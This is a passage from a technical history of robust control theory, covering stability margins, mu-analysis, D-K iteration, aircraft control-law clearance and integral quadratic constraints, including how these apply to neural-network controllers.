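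The example is unusual in that the same disturbance w enters both states, and with that assumption no choice of q and σ raises the upper limit above 1.0625. If the disturbance instead enters only where the control action does, and q = 1, the upper limit is 1.08 for σ = 1, but for σ = 10⁶ the loop is stable for gains from 0.52 to 6.05, close to what full measurement allows. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe this as a recovery procedure, in which the designer adds fictitious noise at the plant's input until the LQR margins return. It works for plants without unstable zeros, but the resulting filter reacts strongly to measurement noise.

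A sensible choice of noise model can therefore avoid the problem, and Lehtomaki and colleagues call Doyle's case extreme. But they also cite a published LQG design with a phase margin below 10 degrees. An optimal design can still have small margins, and Doyle advised checking them in every design.

A trained controller can have the same weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1000, sampled ten times a second, and searched for a controller by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller's parameters to raise a reward. The reward was minus the LQG cost, and the controller was a linear system with four parameters. They ran 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points, computing the rewards exactly to save simulation time. The best controller had an LQG cost 8.3 per cent above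 the optimum and was stable only for plant gains between 0.963 and 1.011. Random perturbations at the plant's input during training improved the margins but reduced performance somewhat.

Fragile problems can also require more data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the extra cost of any method that computes a linear controller from recorded data. The bound depends on how sharply the cost rises when the design uses slightly wrong parameters, and on how much information the recordings contain about those parameters. It can be large for variants of Doyle's plant, in which case every learning algorithm needs a large dataset to keep the extra cost low.

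### Describing what the model leaves out

Checking a design against model error requires a description of how far the real plant H may differ from the nominal model G.

The most direct description is an unknown parameter, such as the tank's coefficient a, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It suits a plant whose equations are right but whose numbers are not. Real plants also have behaviour that the equations omit, such as bending, sensor lags and delays. For these, engineers use dynamic uncertainty, in which Δ stands for any stable linear system with gain at most 1:

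H = G + WΔ (additive error)

H = G(1 + WΔ) (multiplicative error).

The weight W is a known filter that bounds the error at each frequency. In the additive form, |W| is the largest absolute error in the frequency response. In the multiplicative form, it is the largest relative error, so |W| = 0.2 means the response may be wrong by up to 20 per cent, in any direction in the complex plane.

To choose a multiplicative weight from data, an engineer measures the plant's frequency response on several units or under several conditions. The engineer then plots |H/G − 1| against frequency for each measured response H and picks a simple filter whose magnitude lies above all the curves. Scherer notes that relative error is usually small at low frequencies and large at high ones. The tank with an uncertain a is an exception, because its relative error reaches 67 per cent for constant signals (when a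 = 0.7) but only 15 per cent for signals that flip sign every step.

A neglected delay follows the usual pattern. A delay of τ seconds leaves the amplitude of a sine wave unchanged and shifts its phase by ωτ, which gives a relative error of

|e^(−iωτ) − 1| = 2|sin(ωτ/2)|.

The delay hardly affects slow signals. With τ = 0.1 seconds, the error reaches 100 per cent at about 1.7 cycles per second and 200 per cent at 5. At those frequencies the model is almost useless as a description of the plant.

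### The robust stability test

Take a plant with multiplicative error and a controller K that stabilises the nominal model G. Let p be the output of Δ, which adds to the control action u at the plant's input. Then

u = −KG(u + p),

and solving for u gives u = −Tp, where

T = GK/(1 + GK)

is the complementary sensitivity, a quantity that the engineer can compute from the nominal loop. The input to Δ is Wu, which equals −WTp. The whole loop has therefore become two blocks, Δ and −WT. Since Δ has gain at most 1, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability if

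‖WT‖∞ < 1,

where ‖·‖∞ is the peak over frequency. By the converse of the theorem, the condition is also necessary: if the peak is 1 or more, some plant in the set makes the loop unstable.

Suppose the tank has the linear controller u = −kx and the model omits one extra step of delay. The weight W = 1 − 1/z matches the error exactly, and T = k/(z − 0.5 + k). The product WT is largest for signals that flip sign every step, where its size is 2k/(1.5 − k). At k = 0.4 this is 0.73, which is below 1, so the loop is stable. The test succeeds for every positive k below 0.5, although the tank with this delay is stable up to k = 1. The test is stricter because it also covers other plants with an error of the same size. One of them, G(2 − 1/z), triples the response to the fastest signals, whereas the delay only reverses its sign. With that plant, the loop becomes unstable at k = 0.5.

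For Doyle's loop with f = d = 10, |T| peaks at 100 at zero frequency. A constant weight must therefore be below 0.01, which matches the limit from the polynomial. The test is not conservative here, because the worst error at zero frequency is an ordinary rise in gain.

The test can also reveal failures that simulation misses. Scherer considers a flexible satellite,

G(s) = 0.036(s + 25.28)/(s²(s² + bs + 1)),

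where the damping b has the nominal value 0.0396 but may be anywhere from half to twice that. He covers the variation with the weight 1.1s/(s + 0.5), and for his controller ‖WT‖∞ exceeds 1.5, so the loop fails the test. He then reduces the weight to 0.8s/(s + 0.5). Simulations of sampled plants from this smaller set all look stable, yet the peak is about 1.09, which proves that the set contains a plant the controller cannot stabilise.

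That plant need not be a satellite with a different damping, because the weight admits every error of the stated size, including many that no value of b could produce. The failure does not show which kind of error is responsible.

A designer can also try to directly minimise a peak that measures robustness, such as ‖WT‖∞. Safonov and Fan credit Zames with introducing this approach in 1981, when he solved a simple case with one input and one output. It became H-infinity control, which minimises a worst case over frequency instead of the average cost used in LQG.

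### Changes in gain and phase together

Gain and phase margins each describe one kind of error acting alone. A worn actuator may well be both weaker and slower, and a loop with two comfortable margins can fail when gain and phase change together. Scherer gives such a loop. From his formula, it stays stable if its gain alone rises to 2.13 times the nominal value, or if its phase alone shifts by up to about 37 degrees. But a 32 per cent rise in gain combined with a lag of 19 degrees puts the Nyquist curve on −1. The two margins measure the curve's distance from −1 along the real axis and along the unit circle, and this curve comes closest to −1 between those two directions.

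The disk margin covers combined changes by multiplying L by a complex number c, whose size represents a change of gain and whose angle a change of phase. In the symmetric version that Venkataraman and Seiler use, c may lie anywhere in a disc whose diameter on the real axis runs from 1/m to m. The disk margin is the largest m for which the loop stays stable throughout the disc. To compute it, write

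c = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), with |δ| < α.

As δ ranges over its disc, c fills the disc with m = (1 + α)/(1 − α). Instability requires 1 + cL = 0, which rearranges to

δ(1 − L)/(1 + L) = 1.

This is a small-gain problem again, and the largest safe α is one divided by the peak of |(1 − L)/(1 + L)|. For Scherer's loop the peak is about 4.65, which gives α = 0.215 and m = 1.55. The loop tolerates gains from 0.65 to 1.55, phase shifts of up to 24 degrees, and every combination of the two inside the disc. For Doyle's loop with f = d = 10, m is 1.01. Researchers have since trained neural network controllers to meet a required disk margin.

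In machines with several feedback loops, the same difficulty arises between the loops. Lehtomaki and colleagues quote an American military specification for flight control systems that required engineers to vary the gain and phase of one feedback path while holding the others at nominal values. But in flight, changes in speed and altitude alter the effectiveness of all the control surfaces at once.

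Even changing every gain at once may miss a weakness. Lehtomaki and colleagues consider the plant

x₁′ = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂, x₂′ = −x₂ + u₂,

with the controller u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. Both gains can rise without limit, separately or together, and the loop stays stable. But if 8 per cent of the first command leaks into the second channel with its sign reversed, stability is lost. For such systems the distance from −1 becomes the smallest singular value of the matrix I + L, meaning the least that this matrix can stretch a vector. Here it falls to 0.071, which correctly warns of the danger from leakage. It also yields guaranteed gain margins of only 0.93 to 1.08, a very pessimistic figure for a loop whose gains can in fact rise without limit.

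### Collecting the unknowns in one block

A real machine has several uncertain parts in different places. Safonov and Fan date the standard treatment to Safonov's doctoral thesis of 1977, which "pulled out" the uncertain gains and placed them in a single block around a known system. Engineers call the result the linear fractional form. With p for the outputs of the uncertain parts, r for their inputs and e for outside disturbances, it is

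r = Mp + Ne, p = Δr,

where M and N are known linear systems. Eliminating p gives r = (I − MΔ)⁻¹Ne. The unknown Δ enters through an inverse, much as x enters the fraction 1/(1 − mx), hence the name. The robust stability test is the special case M = −WT.

For the satellite, this form removes the unwanted plants from the set. The damping becomes b = 0.0396 + δ, and only the number δ is separated from the rest of the loop. In Scherer's loop, the system M that surrounds δ then has a gain of about 6.0. The largest permitted δ is 0.0396, so the gain product is about 0.24 and the small-gain theorem proves stability for every damping in the stated range. The earlier test, which failed by a wide margin, used the same controller and range of b but a different description of the error.

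The tank can have both an uncertain coefficient, a = 0.5 + δ, and a neuron, φ(x) = k tanh(x). Pulling out both gives

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + p₁(t) − p₂(t), p₁ = δx, p₂ = φ(x).

The known system M now has two inputs and two outputs, and Δ is diagonal with entries δ and φ. Later analyses use the same arrangement for a network with thousands of neurons, each of which becomes another diagonal entry of Δ.

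In *A Multiloop Generalization of the Circle Criterion for Stability Margin Analysis*, Safonov and Athans (1979) gave a stability test for blocks of this kind. Each component may be linear or nonlinear and has its own approximate linear model and error bound, which can vary with frequency if the component is linear. An engineer checks that the loop of approximate models is stable, then computes the largest singular value of a weighted matrix at each frequency. If this value never exceeds 1, the loop is stable under any combination of the permitted errors. They note that the result also follows from the small-gain theorem and is generally conservative.

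The tank example shows where some of that conservatism comes from. Its two-input system M has a gain of 4, and the gain of Δ is the larger of 0.2 and k, so the plain small-gain condition requires k below 0.25. But δ and φ both act on x, and their combined contribution is at most 0.2 + k times its size, so the tank is safe for every k below 0.3, even with a neuron that pushes the wrong way. The plain test's limit is lower because it also covers a Δ with off-diagonal entries, which the tank does not have. Reweighting the two channels recovers part of the lost range. In 1982 Doyle defined the structured singular value to measure exactly how large a block can be when its off-diagonal entries must stay zero.

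## 1982 to the 1990s: the structured singular value and mu-analysis

A small-gain test on one combined block counts errors that cannot occur. Suppose that a loop has two uncertain parts, with inputs r₁ and r₂ and outputs p₁ and p₂. At some frequency, the rest of the loop connects them by

r₁ = 4p₂, r₂ = 0.25p₁.

In the form r = Mp, this is the matrix M = [[0, 4], [0.25, 0]], written row by row. Its largest singular value is 4, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only if the combined block Δ is smaller than 0.25. The Δ that sets this limit has a single nonzero entry, which makes p₂ = 0.25r₁. A signal at r₁ then returns multiplied by 4 × 0.25 = 1, so it never dies out. But r₁ is the input of the first part and p₂ is the output of the second, so this path doesn't exist if the two parts are separate components.

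Separate components obey p₁ = δ₁r₁ and p₂ = δ₂r₂. A signal passes through both components each time it goes round the loop, and is multiplied by 4δ₂ × 0.25δ₁ = δ₁δ₂. It can sustain itself only if δ₁δ₂ = 1, so at least one error must have size 1 or more. The loop therefore tolerates errors four times as large as the small-gain test allows. With 1000 and 0.001 in place of 4 and 0.25, it would tolerate errors 1000 times as large as the test allows. Doyle (1985) notes in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* that such examples are easy to construct and that the test can be arbitrarily conservative.

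### The definition of mu

The structured singular value, written μ, measures the smallest error of the permitted form that lets a signal sustain itself. Such a signal satisfies r = MΔr with r not zero, which is possible exactly when the matrix I − MΔ is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. The definition is

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ for which I − MΔ is singular),

and μ is zero if no permitted Δ makes it singular. The size of Δ is its largest singular value, which for a diagonal Δ is the largest of the |δ|'s. For the matrix above, the smallest such Δ has size 1, so μ = 1.

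The value depends on the permitted form as well as on M. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, work out the two extreme cases. If Δ may be any complex matrix, μ equals the largest singular value of M, and the test is the small-gain test again. If Δ must be a single complex number times the identity, μ equals the spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue. Any other block structure of complex uncertainties lies between these extremes, so

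spectral radius ≤ μ ≤ largest singular value.

The example has eigenvalues +1 and −1, so these bounds put μ between 1 and 4.

A change of units brings the upper bound down. Suppose that an engineer measures both signals of the first component in a unit four times as large. The component's error δ₁ stays the same, because its input and output change together. The matrix M does change, to DMD⁻¹ with D = diag(1/4, 1):

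4 × (1/4) = 1, 0.25 × 4 = 1, so DMD⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

The largest singular value of this matrix is 1, which equals μ. Engineers call the procedure D-scaling. The upper bound on μ is the smallest singular-value bound that any permitted D gives. When Δ contains a full matrix block, D must apply the same factor to all of that block's signals.

The search for D is convex. Packard and Doyle show that D brings the largest singular value below β exactly when X = D² satisfies the linear matrix inequality

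MᵀXM − β²X < 0

For a complex M, the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose. With X = diag(x, 1), the example gives the conditions 0.0625 < β²x and 16x < β². For β = 1.1, any x from 0.052 to 0.075 satisfies both. As β falls towards 1, the range shrinks to x = 1/16, the square of the factor 1/4 above.

### Sweeping over frequency

In a real loop, M is a frequency response. An engineer first rescales each uncertain part so that its bound is 1, which moves the actual bounds into M, then computes μ at each frequency. The loop is stable for every permitted error exactly when the nominal loop is stable and the peak of μ is below 1. If the peak is 0.5, the errors could be twice as large as assumed before any could destabilise the loop.

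The tank of the earlier sections has an uncertain coefficient with error at most 0.2 and a neuron with gain at most k. If an unknown linear element of the same gain stands in for the neuron, the determinant gives

μ = (0.2 + k)/√(1.25 − cos ω).

The peak, at ω = 0, is 2(0.2 + k). This gives the limit of 0.3 found earlier by hand, whereas the plain small-gain test gave 0.25.

For larger problems nobody can compute μ directly from its definition, so software computes an upper and a lower bound. D-scaling gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, the software searches for a permitted Δ that makes I − MΔ singular, and one divided by the size of any such Δ is a lower bound on μ. If the upper bound peaks at 0.8, the loop is certain to be stable for errors up to 1.25 times the assumed size. If the lower bound peaks at 0.7, the software has found an error 1.43 times the assumed size that destabilises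 the loop. Stability is then undecided only for errors between those two sizes. If the lower bound exceeds 1, the destabilising error is smaller than the assumed size, and engineers can simulate it as a counterexample.

Doyle reports that the upper bound is exact for up to three complex blocks if none of them repeats. He knew of a four-block case with a gap, but extensive numerical trials had found no gap above about 15 per cent. The lower-bound search would give μ exactly if it always found the best Δ, but it can stop at a local optimum, so a wide gap between the bounds is often a reason to restart the search from another guess. When one uncertain quantity appears in several places, it repeats along the diagonal. Doyle's early evidence suggested that the upper bound stayed close to μ in this case too, but Doyle, Packard and Zhou (1991) state in *Review of LFTs, LMIs, and μ* that it can be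 much larger.

Computing μ only on a grid of frequencies is another source of error, because lightly damped structures, such as an aircraft's wings, produce high, narrow peaks in μ that can fall between the grid points. If the grid misses a peak, even the "guaranteed" upper bound is wrong. Roos, Döll and Biannic (2012), in *Flight Control Laws*, describe a method from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that avoids the grid. It computes the scalings at one frequency, raises the bound slightly, and uses an eigenvalue calculation to find the whole interval of frequencies on which the same scalings still prove that bound. It then moves to a frequency outside the interval and repeats these steps until the intervals cover the full range.

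### Performance as one more uncertainty

A loop can remain stable under every permitted error and still perform badly. In *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982) introduced μ as a basis for measuring both performance and stability.

The method uses the converse of the small-gain theorem. Let d be the disturbances and e the errors that the controller should keep small, weighted so that the performance requirement is a gain from d to e below 1. The loop meets this requirement exactly when no stable block of gain at most 1, connected from e back to d, can destabilise it. An engineer therefore adds such a block, Δ_P, to the diagram, although it corresponds to nothing in the machine. If the enlarged loop is stable for every combination of permitted Δ and Δ_P, then the original loop meets its performance requirement for every permitted Δ. One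 μ test on the larger matrix, with the structure diag(Δ, Δ_P), determines whether it does.

Skogestad and Morari (1989), in *Robust Performance of Decentralized Control Systems by Independent Designs*, give the matrix for a plant with relative error w_I at its input and a requirement that |w_P S| stay at or below 1. Here S = 1/(1 + GK) is the sensitivity, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the plant's output:

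M = [[−w_I KSG, −w_I KS], [w_P SG, w_P S]].

With one input and one output, the determinant of I − MΔ reduces to 1 + w_I Tδ₁ − w_P Sδ₂, where T is again the complementary sensitivity. Hence

μ = |w_I T| + |w_P S|.

The first term alone is the robust stability test, and the second alone is performance on the nominal model.

In the tank example with the linear controller u = −x, suppose the relative error is at most 20 per cent and no disturbance to the temperature may be amplified more than four times. Both terms are largest for signals that flip sign at every step, where |T| = 2 and |S| = 3. The robust stability term is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the nominal performance term is 3/4 = 0.75. Both are below 1, so the loop passes each test separately. But μ is 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15, which is above 1, so some permitted plant violates the requirement. For example, if the plant's gain is 20 per cent above the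 model's, the loop amplifies the disturbance five times. The loop just passes if the error bound is divided by 1.15 and the permitted amplification is multiplied by 1.15, which gives 17.4 per cent and 4.6.

### Designing a controller with D-K iteration

Finding a controller that makes the peak of μ small is harder than computing μ for a given one. The usual method, D-K iteration, replaces μ by its upper bound and looks for a controller K and scalings D that together minimise

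‖D M(K) D⁻¹‖∞,

where M(K) is the loop that surrounds the uncertainty when the controller is K. With D fixed, this is an H-infinity control problem, for which Doyle had a complete solution by 1985. With K fixed, finding the best D at each frequency is a convex problem. The designer then fits a stable filter, with a stable inverse, through those values of D, designs a new controller for the rescaled loop, and continues until the peak stops falling.

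Each half-step finds its own optimum, but alternating between them may still miss the best pair. For example, the function (1 − xy)² is convex in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x, and its minimum is 0, reached at points such as x = y = 1. But at x = y = 0, changing either variable alone leaves the value at 1, so an alternating search that starts there never moves. Packard and Doyle wrote in 1993 that nobody had found a convex method for minimising even the upper bound over the controller.

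### Real parameters and computing limits

A mass or an aerodynamic coefficient is a real number, but the D-scaling bound allows each δ to be complex, which corresponds to an error that can shift a signal in time. The resulting test is safe but may be too strict. Restricting δ to real values, however, can make μ jump when M changes only slightly. If M is a single number, then 1 − Mδ can be zero for a real δ only if M is real, so μ is 2 when M = 2 and 0 when M = 2 + 0.001i. Young, Newlin and Doyle (1991), in *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty*, question the value of a robustness measure that can jump like this, given that no model is exact. The remedy they describe adds a small complex part to each real parameter, on the ground that real plants always have some unmodelled lag.

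Computing μ exactly with real parameters is also NP-hard. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Young and colleagues concluded that practical programs should aim for good bounds on typical problems with fewer than 100 real parameters. Their upper bound adds a second set of scalings, called G, which uses the fact that a real parameter cannot shift a signal's phase. On a workstation of the time, computing the upper and lower bounds took about 10 seconds for problems of size 10 and two to three minutes for size 50.

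Where the bounds were too far apart, they used branch and bound, which splits one parameter's range in two, computes new bounds on each half, and discards pieces that cannot contain the worst case. With crude bounds that were quick to compute, the number of steps grew exponentially with the number of parameters, and many problems were still unsolved after 1,000 steps. Every test problem finished fairly quickly when they used the good bounds and chose carefully which range to split. Even so, the number of steps in any such scheme still grows exponentially in the worst case.

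Finding a destabilising set of real parameters is difficult too, because the standard search often fails to converge. Roos and colleagues add the same small complex parts to help it converge. They then start from the real parts of the result and adjust them with linear programs until one of the loop's eigenvalues reaches the stability boundary.

### The space shuttle during re-entry

Doyle, Lenz and Packard (1986), in *Design Examples Using μ-Synthesis*, applied these methods to the Space Shuttle's lateral control system, which banks and turns the vehicle, at Mach 0.9 shortly before landing. The airflow at that speed is partly subsonic and partly supersonic. Theory, computation and wind tunnel tests all predict it poorly, and there was little flight data from the Shuttle. The main uncertainty was in nine aerodynamic coefficients, which relate side forces and turning moments to the sideslip,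 aileron and rudder angles.

They compared the existing controller, which they called BrandX, with two new ones, and chose the performance weights so that BrandX's behaviour set the standard. An H-infinity controller designed without regard to the uncertainty performed only slightly better than BrandX on the nominal model, so they judged BrandX a very good nominal design. But tiny errors in the coefficients destabilised the H-infinity loop. BrandX was far more robust, although μ for its loop exceeded 1, so some combination of coefficients within the assumed errors would make it unstable. The controller from D-K iteration stayed stable for every such combination, but its nominal performance was slightly worse and it narrowly missed the robust performance target. Another design, for which they cut the assumed errors to a quarter, performed slightly better than BrandX on the nominal model and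 was still more robust than BrandX.

The test treated the coefficients as complex, so the result for BrandX might have come from errors that no real coefficient could produce. This is unlikely, because a separate search over real values gave a lower bound close to the complex μ. The model also left out the vehicle's flexibility and all nonlinear effects, and the version of BrandX in the study lacked the filters that handle bending. Doyle and his co-authors warned against drawing serious conclusions about the Shuttle itself. Even so, the Honeywell division responsible for validating the flight control system was already using μ alongside its usual trial-and-error search for bad coefficients.

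### Clearing flight control laws

Before a new fighter aircraft flies, its manufacturer must show that the control laws are safe throughout the permitted range of speeds, altitudes and angles of attack. European manufacturers did this by checking every combination of the uncertain parameters' extreme values at a grid of flight conditions. With n parameters there are 2ⁿ combinations, so five parameters give 32 and fifteen give 32,768. This method can also miss the worst case, which may lie between the extremes.

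In *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Bates, Mannchen and colleagues analysed pitch control in a model of the Harrier, a jet that can land vertically, at seven flight conditions with five uncertain parameters. At three of the conditions, the worst case for the stability margins lay inside the parameter range. At one of these, on a scale from −1 to 1, the worst moment of inertia was 0.09 and the worst centre-of-gravity position was 0.14. The industrial method had picked −1 and 1, so it reported a better margin than the true worst case. μ-analysis was also faster than the industrial method when there were more than eight uncertain parameters. In a separate test for unstable eigenvalues, the two methods gave almost identical results.

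Narrow peaks also caused a problem in the Harrier study. When Bates and colleagues raised the number of frequencies from 50 to 100, the computed peak of μ fell, because none of the new points lay as close to the true peak as the best of the old ones. The bounds agreed, at a peak of 0.860, only after they let the program search over frequency as well.

The Harrier work was part of a project that ran from 1999 to 2002, in which GARTEUR, a European aeronautical research group, compared five new analysis methods. Selier, Fielding and colleagues (2004) report in *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* that ten flight control specialists from industry valued μ-analysis because one test can clear a whole region of parameter values, including the points between the corners. But the specialists found it too conservative for final clearance and hard to apply to nonlinear requirements,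 such as a limit on the angle of attack during a sharp pull-up. They recommended it for the end of the design phase or the start of clearance. They preferred a numerical search for the worst case, which works for any requirement that engineers can compute but is not guaranteed to find it. Civil manufacturers, who rely more on nonlinear analysis, found μ-analysis even less useful for clearance.

Preparing the model was another obstacle, since engineers first had to turn a nonlinear simulation into linear fractional form. By 2012, Roos and colleagues nonetheless described μ-analysis as "close to mature", although large models in which uncertain parameters repeat many times remained difficult. Commercial software still includes μ-analysis, and MathWorks' *Control of Aircraft Lateral Axis Using Mu Synthesis* takes users through a design for an aircraft approaching a runway.

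### Why an activation function falls outside the standard test

Standard μ-analysis assumes that M is linear and that each uncertain part is either a constant real parameter or a linear time-invariant system. A neuron is neither, and replacing it with an unknown constant gain can give a false proof, as the two-step loop in the section on the 1960s shows.

That loop, x(t+1) = θx(t) − 0.8x(t−1), is stable for every constant θ between −1.8 and 1.8, and μ with a real parameter gives exactly that range. Now replace θx by a network φ(x) with four ReLU neurons:

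φ(x) = 0.2 − 0.6 ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.6 ReLU(x − 2).

The ratio φ(x)/x stays between −0.1 and 0.4, well inside the safe range. But φ(1) = 0.4 and φ(2) = −0.2, so if two successive states are 1 and 2, the next states are −1, −2, 1, 2, and the cycle repeats forever.

Treating the network as a complex uncertainty avoids the false proof here, because the permitted size is then 0.2 and the network's gain is 0.4. With several uncertain parts, however, even the complex test can give a false proof, because it considers each frequency separately. Unlike a linear part, a tanh neuron turns a sine wave into a mixture that includes three times the original frequency. D-scalings that vary with frequency have the same weakness. Such a D is a filter, and placing a linear scalar part between the filter and its inverse leaves that part unchanged, but doing the same to a neuron can produce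 an element with a larger gain.

A constant D is safe because rescaling a neuron's input and output by the same fixed factor does not change its gain. In their 1991 review, Doyle and colleagues state that a test with the same scalings at every frequency covers uncertain parts that vary with time and, suitably interpreted, nonlinear parts with bounded gain. But constant scalings give a stricter test than μ, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. The review also cites work by Michael Safonov that lets D vary with frequency, within restrictions that keep the proof valid for nonlinear elements of bounded slope, such as tanh and ReLU.

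## The 1990s: integral quadratic constraints

By 1990 engineers had a suitable test for most kinds of difficult component taken alone: D-scaling for linear model errors, the circle criterion for a single nonlinear element, and passivity for parts that only absorb energy. Real loops mix these components, so a useful proof has to cover them together. A tank, for example, may have a heater that reaches its maximum output, a delay of unknown length and a coefficient that drifts.

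Megretski and Rantzer's *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997) brought these tests under one theorem, which they had set out two years earlier in a technical report of the same name. They describe each component by an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), an inequality that its input and output signals always satisfy. *Integral quadratic constraints*, a project page from the Swedish university KTH, credits the idea to the Russian mathematician Yakubovich in the 1960s. According to Megretski and Rantzer, hard computations and restrictive rules about causality had held back the older theory. Algorithms for linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) had largely removed the computational obstacle, and the new theorem removed the causality one.

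### Describing a component by its signals

Let v be the signal that enters an uncertain or nonlinear component Δ, and w the signal that leaves it. For the tank's neuron, v is the temperature deviation x and w is k tanh(x). Since w has the same sign as v and is never larger than k times v,

2w(kv − w) ≥ 0

at every time step. This is the sector bound again. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in v and w with the matrix [[0, k], [k, −2]], and its sum over time is also non-negative.

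The general definition allows the matrix to change with frequency. A component satisfies the IQC defined by Π if

∫ [v̂(ω); ŵ(ω)]* Π(ω) [v̂(ω); ŵ(ω)] dω ≥ 0

for every input v of finite energy. Here v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of the two signals, which give their content at each frequency, and the star stands for the conjugate transpose. The matrix Π(ω) is the multiplier. Only the total over all frequencies has to be non-negative, so the constraint can hold for a tanh neuron, which the frequency-by-frequency test of μ-analysis does not cover.

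There is an equivalent definition in time. One can always split a rational Π into Ψ*JΨ, where Ψ is a stable filter and J is a constant symmetric matrix. Pass v and w through the filter and call its output z. By Parseval's theorem, which equates energy computed in time with energy computed over frequency, the IQC then becomes

Σ z(t)ᵀ J z(t) ≥ 0,

summed over all time. For the neuron's sector bound the filter does nothing, z is just the pair (v, w), and J is the matrix above.

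### The theorem and its conditions

The loop consists of Δ and a known linear system G, which includes any minus signs:

v = Gw + f, w = Δ(v) + e,

where f and e are disturbances. G must be stable, and Δ must be causal and have finite gain. The loop is stable if a multiplier Π exists such that

1. for every τ from 0 to 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well-posed;
2. for every τ from 0 to 1, τΔ satisfies the IQC defined by Π;
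3. for some ε > 0, [G(ω); I]* Π(ω) [G(ω); I] ≤ −εI at every frequency.

Condition 3 concerns only the known system G. For an input w, the pair (Gw, w) makes the quadratic expression negative, whereas every pair that Δ can produce makes it zero or positive. A finite-energy signal that sustained itself without disturbances would have to meet both requirements at once, so no such signal exists. Well-posedness means that the loop equations have exactly one solution, which depends causally on the disturbances.

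The theorem is false without the scaling by τ. With the linear controller w = 2x, the tank follows x(t+1) = −1.5x(t), so the loop is unstable. The controller has a gain of at least 2, so it satisfies w² − 4v² ≥ 0, an IQC with Π = [[−4, 0], [0, 1]]. The tank's amplification is at least 2/3 at every frequency, so the expression in condition 3 is at most 1 − 4 × 4/9 = −0.78, and condition 3 holds. Only condition 2 fails, because half of this controller has a gain of 1 and violates the constraint. As the controller is scaled up from zero, the loop loses stability at three quarters of full strength, where k = 1.5, and an inequality that holds only at full strength cannot be used to detect this.

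The proof follows the same path from zero to full strength. At τ = 0 there is no feedback and the loop is stable. Conditions 2 and 3 together give a bound

‖v‖ ≤ c‖v − τGΔ(v)‖,

with the same constant c for every τ. If the loop is stable at some τ, a small-gain argument shows that it remains stable when τ rises by anything less than 1/(c‖G‖‖Δ‖). That step does not shrink along the way, so finitely many steps reach τ = 1.

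Condition 2 needs no separate check for most multipliers in use. If the upper-left block of Π is never negative and the lower-right block is never positive, then every τΔ satisfies the constraint whenever Δ does. The false proof above used a multiplier with the opposite signs.

### The earlier tests as choices of multiplier

For the tank, G(ω) = −1/(e^(iω) − 0.5), and each classical test corresponds to one constant Π:

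| Test | Π | What condition 3 requires | Result for the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | [[k², 0], [0, −1]] | k times the size of G is below 1 | k below 0.5 |
| Passivity | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | the real part of G is negative | fails |
| Circle criterion, sector [0, k] | [[0, k], [k, −2]] | the real part of G is below 1/k | k below 1.5 |

The last two results both come from signals that flip sign at every step, where the real part of G peaks at 2/3.

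D-scaling fits too. Suppose that Δ is diagonal and each entry is a linear system with gain at most 1. Choose Π = [[X, 0], [0, −X]], where X is a positive diagonal matrix that may vary with frequency. Condition 3 becomes

G*XG − X < 0,

which is the convex test for the upper bound on μ, with X = D² and the bound set to 1.

An analyst can also add multipliers together, because the sum of two non-negative integrals is non-negative. If Δ satisfies the constraints defined by Π₁, Π₂ and so on, it also satisfies the one defined by λ₁Π₁ + λ₂Π₂ + ... for any non-negative weights. Megretski and Rantzer add a converse. If no choice of weights passes the test, some bounded component satisfies all of these constraints and destabilises the loop. The conservatism therefore comes from the choice of constraints, and an analyst whose proof fails has to find more constraints that the component satisfies.

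Their report supplies a list of such facts, from which these entries come:

| What is known about the component | Π | Free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, time-invariant, gain at most 1 | [[x(ω), 0], [0, −x(ω)]] | any x(ω) ≥ 0 |
| Multiplication by a real constant between −1 and 1 | [[x(ω), iy(ω)], [−iy(ω), −x(ω)]] | any x(ω) ≥ 0 and any real y(ω) |
| Multiplication by a real number between −1 and 1 that varies with time | [[x, 0], [0, −x]] | a constant x ≥ 0 |
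| Change in a signal caused by a delay of at most τ₀ | [[x(ω)ψ(ω), 0], [0, −x(ω)]] | any x(ω) ≥ 0; ψ(ω) is an upper bound on the squared relative error of the delay |
| Function in the sector [a, b] | [[−2ab, a + b], [a + b, −2]] | none |
| Function with slope between 0 and k | [[0, kF*], [kF, −F − F*]] | a filter F of the Zames–Falb type |

The third entry allows only constant scalings, a restriction Doyle and colleagues had noted in 1991. Slowly changing parameters fall between the second and third entries. Megretski and Rantzer give a family of multipliers for a parameter with a bounded rate of change. The family approaches the constant-parameter case as the bound goes to zero and the case of arbitrarily fast change as the bound goes to infinity.

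### Zames–Falb multipliers

A sector bound also covers gains that vary with time, but a trained neuron applies the same function at every step, and that function never decreases. The last entry in the table uses both facts. *Zames–Falb multipliers for absolute stability* (Carrasco, Turner and Heath, 2016) traces the idea to R. O'Shea, who proposed such multipliers in 1966. George Zames and Peter Falb treated them rigorously in 1968, and O'Shea's part was later largely forgotten.

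Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, gives a short derivation. Let φ be a function that never decreases and passes through zero. Its integral F₀(x), the area under the graph from 0 to x, is then convex, so for any two numbers a and b

(a − b)φ(a) ≥ F₀(a) − F₀(b).

Put a = x(t) and b = x(t − s), and sum over all t. The right-hand side cancels, because both terms add up the same values, and what remains is

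Σ x(t)φ(x(t)) ≥ Σ x(t − s)φ(x(t)) for every shift s, forwards or backwards.

A signal is thus at least as well aligned with its own output as with the output of any shifted copy. Now take non-negative weights h_s that add up to at most 1. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them gives

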